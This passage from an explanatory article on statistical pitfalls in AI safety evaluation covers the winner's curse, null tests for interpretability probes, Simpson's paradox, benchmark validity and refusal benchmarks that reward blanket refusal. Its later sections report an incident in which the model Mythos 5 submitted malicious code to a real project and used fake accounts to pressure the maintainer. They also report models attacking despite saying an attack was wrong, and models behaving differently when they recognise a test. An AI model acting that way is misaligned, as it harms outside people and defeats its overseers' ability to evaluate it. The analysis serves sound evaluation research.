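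The curve also depends on which options the researchers think of. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) addresses this by having AI agents with opposing viewpoints analyse the same survey data on immigration and support for welfare. The agents' logs yielded 4,392 specifications, far more than one analyst would list by hand. The agents' choices of analysis differed systematically by viewpoint, and some of those choices consistently shifted the result. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) draws such curves for ten published papers and marks the three choices in each that most often overturned the finding.

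### Why the safest-looking version disappoints

When a company tests many versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores best, that version is usually both better and luckier than average. The luck doesn't carry over to new requests, so its test score usually overstates how well it will perform. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose the company writes 20 versions of its agent's instructions. Their true leak rates average 2% and vary around that with a standard deviation *s* of 0.2 percentage points. The company tests each version on its own sample of requests, which adds random error with a standard error *e*. The observed rates then have a standard deviation *σ* = √(*s*² + *e*²), and on average the lowest of 20 lies 1.87*σ* below the mean. Only a share *s*²/*σ*² of that advantage is real. The winner therefore looks safer than it is by

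1.87 × *σ* × (1 − *s*²/*σ*²).

The 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 draws from a standard bell curve. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same formula and gives 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16.

| Requests per version | Winner's leak rate in the test | Winner's leak rate on fresh requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
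| 100,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

With 1,000 requests per version, the company would believe that it had nearly halved the leak rate, when the true reduction was about a tenth. It would probably also have missed the best of the 20 versions, which has a true leak rate of about 1.6%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two errors in the winner's estimate: its distance from the winner's own true value, and its distance from the true value of the best option. Corrections for multiple tests fix neither error, because they help to decide whether there is a difference, but not how large it is.

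Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems that improve themselves. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking requests and solving mathematics problems. After each round, a program kept the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current instruction. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 items never used for selection. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most rewrites made the instruction worse, so many of the apparent improvements were luck.

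Hu and Tang found that scoring both the original and the final version on 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, though individual estimates were still off by about six points. Measuring a leak rate of 1% or 2% would require a far larger fresh sample.

Selecting the best result can also distort public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers and some developers could test several versions privately before publishing one. In a simulation, testing 20 versions and publishing only the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. This can lift a weaker family of models above a stronger one whose developer submits only one version.

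### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of AI models has a similar problem. Researchers look for the parts of a network that represent an idea or cause a behaviour, and some hope to use them to detect deception or other dangers. But several of their main methods also find plausible structure in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For example, some maps of which parts of an image matter to a network still look sensible after researchers randomise its weights. Sparse autoencoders, which break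 a network's activity into separate features, also find seemingly meaningful features in random networks.

In the paper's example, the researchers randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model from Google, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated its internal activity with whether each review was positive. Many of the correlations had p-values below 5%. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove them, as it would for the salmon. But the researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity, and it predicted the sentiment better than chance. No correction removes that result, because the activity does contain information about sentiment. Words such as "awful" enter the network with the text, and random layers do not erase them.

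A better comparison repeats the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks. If *T* measures how well the explanation fits, such as the probe's accuracy, then

p-value = (1 + the number of random networks with *T* at least as high as the trained network's) / (*B* + 1).

The researchers applied this test with 100 random networks to three kinds of probe:

- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks.
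- For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.
- For the map coordinates of place names, in the small model Pythia-160M, much of the information was already in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. The last layers of the trained model still did clearly better than random ones.

Shuffling the labels provides a different null test. The researchers keep the trained network but randomly reassign the labels "positive" and "negative" among the reviews. A probe that does no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones has found nothing. But a probe on a random network can pass this test, because the words themselves predict the sentiment. The test therefore shows whether the network's activity contains information about sentiment, but a comparison with random weights is needed to show whether training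 added any.

The customer-service company could use both tests on a probe meant to warn of an imminent leak. If the probe is right 85% of the time on the real agent and 84% on randomised copies, it mostly detects words in the request. The company should also count how many probes it tests. Testing one on each of 12 layers makes 12 tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.42%. With 100 random networks, the p-value can't fall below about 1%, so no layer could pass. The company would need at least 239.

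Passing these tests doesn't prove that the agent uses the information, because a probe can detect a customer's nationality from activity that has no effect on the reply. To find out whether the agent uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

Even then, several incompatible explanations may fit. Suppose two components, A and B, both detect a certain trick question, and either one is enough to make the agent leak. With B switched off, the agent still leaks on exactly the same questions, so A alone seems to explain the behaviour. With A switched off, B alone seems to explain it. A random network would be unlikely to match either result, so both explanations would pass the null test. But a company that removed only A, believing it was the cause, would not prevent any leaks. It would discover that either component is enough only by activating each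 one on a harmless question and seeing the agent leak both times. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which of these experiments to run.

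## When does a safety score reflect something other than safety?

Larger samples and corrections for multiple tests protect a company from chance findings, but they don't help when something other than safety actually affects the score. More data will then only confirm the misleading result. Suppose the company compares two agents, A and B, on 1,000 requests each.

| Leaks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
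| Routine requests | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Hard requests | 80 of 800 (10%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| All requests | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |

Agent A leaks less often than B on both easy and hard requests, yet its overall leak rate is twice as high, because 80% of its requests were hard, compared with 20% of B's. Difficulty is a confounder here because it raises the leak rate and differs between the two agents. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

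The 95% interval for the difference between the overall rates is 2.1 to 6.3 percentage points, so B's lead would be highly significant in a statistical test. With 100 times as many requests in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 4.0 and 4.4 points, and the company would be even more confident in choosing the wrong agent.

### Stratifying and reweighting

To stratify is to compare the agents separately within each kind of request, as the first two rows of the table do. To get a single figure for each agent, the company can then reweight the results by the share of each kind in real use. If 90% of real requests are routine, the reweighted leak rates are

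A: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, and B: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.0%.

With these leak rates, A is the safer agent whatever the mix of requests. If each agent were better at a different kind of request, which one was safer would depend on the mix.

Before reweighting, the comparison gave a seemingly conclusive but wrong result. The 95% interval for the reweighted difference runs from 0.5 points in B's favour to 2.7 in A's, so the company can't yet tell which agent is safer. Most of the uncertainty comes from A's routine requests, which carry 90% of the weight but number only 200.

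Stratifying deals only with confounders that the company has recorded. Giving both agents the same requests, or assigning requests at random, also deals with the ones nobody thought of. The company should avoid stratifying by anything the agent can influence. Suppose A asks for extra identification when a request looks suspicious, which makes those conversations longer. Comparing only short conversations would leave out the cases that A handled carefully and keep the ones where it noticed nothing, so A would look worse than it is.

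### How selection can create a link

Choosing which systems to study can create an association where none exists. Suppose 400 systems fall into four groups of 100: capable and safe, capable and unsafe, weak and safe, and weak and unsafe. Capability and safety are then unrelated. But if nobody publishes results for the weak and unsafe systems, only 300 remain. Half of the capable systems and all of the weak ones are now safe. The correlation between capability and safety becomes −0.5, and a researcher might conclude that capability makes systems dangerous. Collecting results for thousands more published systems would not change this.

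### Safety benchmarks and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far safety benchmarks measure general capability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on the benchmark and their ranking by capabilities score.

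Developers often treat MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks of how well a model's answers match human preferences, as measures of alignment. Both correlated strongly with capability, MT-Bench at 78.7% and Chatbot Arena at 62.1%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. The two benchmarks correlated about as strongly with the amount of computation used in training, so a developer could raise its "alignment" score just by training a larger model.

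These correlations come from few models. With 26 independent models, an approximate 95% interval for the Chatbot Arena correlation runs from 27% to 83%, so the true correlation could be low by the researchers' own standard. The correlations also depend on the range of models tested, from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time. If the relationship were linear and capability varied only a quarter as much, MT-Bench's correlation would fall from 79% to about 30%. A benchmark's scores can therefore track capability closely across all models, while the differences between the few leading models reflect something else.

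A high correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a benchmark is wrong, because capability may improve some kinds of safety. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, although they could do more harm if used maliciously. For example, a customer-service agent might leak customer information because it isn't competent enough to distinguish two customers at the same address, and a more capable model might avoid that mistake.

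A partial correlation helps to separate these possibilities. It measures whether a benchmark still predicts safety among equally capable models, and its sign depends on

*r*(benchmark, safety) − *r*(benchmark, capability) × *r*(capability, safety).

Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.6 with safety in use and 0.8 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.75 with safety in use. The partial correlation between the benchmark and safety in use, controlling for capability, is zero because 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. More capable models are safer in this example, but the benchmark adds nothing to what a general ability test would show. That may not matter to a customer who only wants fewer leaks, but it should matter to someone funding safety research, since ordinary progress in capability would have produced the same score. The calculation requires a measure of safety in use, which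 is usually unavailable.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Safety benchmarks may also measure several different things under one name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Item response theory comes from human testing, where it separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, the probability that a model gives the response the benchmark rewards is

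1 / ( 1 + exp[ −*a*(*θ* − *b*) ] ),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores, looking for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations. One factor explained only 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table lists the three factors by the names the researchers gave them.

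| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a text-comparison model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | matching of text strings |

OR-Bench-Hard scores models on answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which score refusal of harmful requests, tended to do badly on it, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. Averaging all eight benchmarks rewards indiscriminate refusal, because five of them test refusal of harmful requests and only OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless ones. A model that refused everything could average 83% on those six. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the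 weights in any combined score.

The factor names are less certain than the finding that one number is not enough. The researchers say that they can't clearly decide between two factors and three, and that the names summarise patterns in the data rather than validated concepts. The last column of the table shows that the three groups of benchmarks match three kinds of scoring exactly, so some of the correlation within each group could come from errors that its scoring methods share. Scoring all the answers with the same judge would test this. None of the eight benchmarks tests general ability, so the factors alone don't update the correlations from 2024.

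### Alarming words in test items

A model may refuse a test request because the intent is harmful or because the wording is alarming. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, rely heavily on openly alarming language that few real attackers would use. The ten models they tested obeyed far more requests when the same intent was expressed without such language, so the models' good scores had depended largely on the wording.

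Many of AdvBench's 520 requests repeat the same phrases so often that they are nearly copies of one another. By one measure of similarity, more than 45% had a near-identical partner. With a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with almost 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Because the requests are clustered, a run with no failures on AdvBench is weaker evidence of safety than the same result on 520 independent requests.

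A factorial design can separate wording from intent. Suppose the company writes requests with every combination of the two, and its agent refuses them at these rates:

| | Alarming wording | Ordinary wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | 98% | 30% |
| Harmless intent | 60% | 2% |

If the company tested only alarming harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, it would see refusal rates of 98% and 2% and think that the agent recognised intent almost perfectly. In the full table, alarming words raise the refusal rate by 63 points on average, while harmful intent raises it by only 33. Wording is part of what the test measures, as the answer format was in Gringras's experiment.

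### Answers about behaviour and actual behaviour

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers poorly predict what an agent built on the same model does. A questionnaire gives the model a short description that states the important facts, and usually a few options to choose from. An agent has to find those facts among emails, files and messages, can take many kinds of action, and sees the results before it acts again. Psychologists would ask whether the questionnaire has construct validity, which here means that people whose answers indicate a trait also show it in their behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say the question is empirical and still open.

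An incident in July 2026 led to an unusually direct comparison of a model's answers with its behaviour. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 left the bounds of a cybersecurity test. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

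*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the incident, describes a simulation that recreated the situation. On long tasks, a model periodically continues from a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers added to this summary evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

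After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked in every run even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%, Wilson interval 4% to 30%). The model would have scored as safe on a questionnaire about the same situations in which it attacked. Six of the seven models showed a gap between their answers and their behavior, but its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

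### When models recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They read the models' written reasoning to find the main reason for not trying.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
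| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

The two scores of 0% may mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so its score may reflect a lack of skill. A more capable model with the same disposition could attack more often. OpenAI's later models attacked more often, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported.

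The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also wrote far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they reliably act as intended). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Only better alignment would make the models safer in real use.

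Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, in about 60% of runs. For recognition alone to lower its attack rate to Opus 5's 1%, the model would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. If it recognised the test in only 70% of runs, it would still attack in 18%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the improvement. The models' written reasoning can't show whether recognition was that common, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

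Other beliefs can make a model look less safe than it is. A model that believes its target is simulated may attack more readily than it would attack a real person. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score of 32% could be too high as a forecast of real behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence. Mythos 5 also called real targets simulated, often for reasons that did not support that conclusion.

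The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. In a simulation of a separate incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models attacked in at most 1% of runs. Mythos 5 was the most dangerous of the three in both tests, but neither test gives a reliable estimate of how often the models would cause harm in real use. Both tests were also based on incidents in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, which may make it look worse than the other two.

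### Separating recognition from better behaviour

Comparing only the runs in which no model mentioned a test would not solve the problem, because suspicion arises during the run and the model influences it, just as it influences the length of a conversation. A model that thinks carefully about whether an attack is allowed may also be more likely to notice that it is in a test. If so, the remaining runs would include too many in which the model was careless.

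Patterns in the scores only sometimes reveal that a model is being more cautious because it knows it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the extra caution applied only to some items, it produced an improbable pattern of answers, and a statistical check flagged 80% to 100% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When it applied to every item, the check flagged only 18% to 20% of runs under two of the three wordings, because the models then looked like ordinary strict models. Comparing the models' ability with an earlier estimate flagged 84%. If a model had recognised every test so far, though, the earlier estimate would be distorted in the same way.

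A better approach is to change how much a scenario looks like a test and leave everything else alone. Testers could prepare two versions of each scenario, one with strong signs of a test and one with few, and run both an older and a newer model on each. The two explanations, in their pure forms, predict different attack rates:

| Explanation of the improvement | Model | Few signs of a test | Strong signs of a test |
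|---|---|---|---|
| Better alignment | older | 60% | 60% |
| Better alignment | newer | 1% | 1% |
| Recognition of tests | older | 60% | 60% |
| Recognition of tests | newer | 60% | 1% |

The table assumes that the older model seldom recognises a test, even from strong signs. The explanations then differ only in how often the newer model attacks when there are few signs. Real results would probably fall in between and show how much each explanation contributes. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% in the newer model's attack rate with 80% power would take about 280 independent runs of each version.

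This design can borrow the method of editing summaries from AISI's experiments, which changes what a model has read without changing its task, but it needs different edits. Telling a model that its target is a real person may make a test less obvious, but it also makes the attack look more harmful, so either could cause a change in the attack rate. The two versions should therefore give the same facts about the target and differ only in details such as an implausible company name. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Beliefs about being watched can therefore change what the model says, but the finding does not show whether they change how often it attacks.

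Developers can also vary the training. Anthropic found that a model trained on more alignment exercises showed less biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in favour of continuing the task) on a test not used in training. This supports the view that training explains part of the improvement. But the exercises could also teach a model to recognise tests, so the developer would need to run both versions of each scenario before and after the extra training.

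The experiment works only if the version with few signs lowers recognition. Testers should check this by asking some of the models afterwards what they thought the task was for. Lowering recognition may be difficult with the newest models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their experiments with edited summaries because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.
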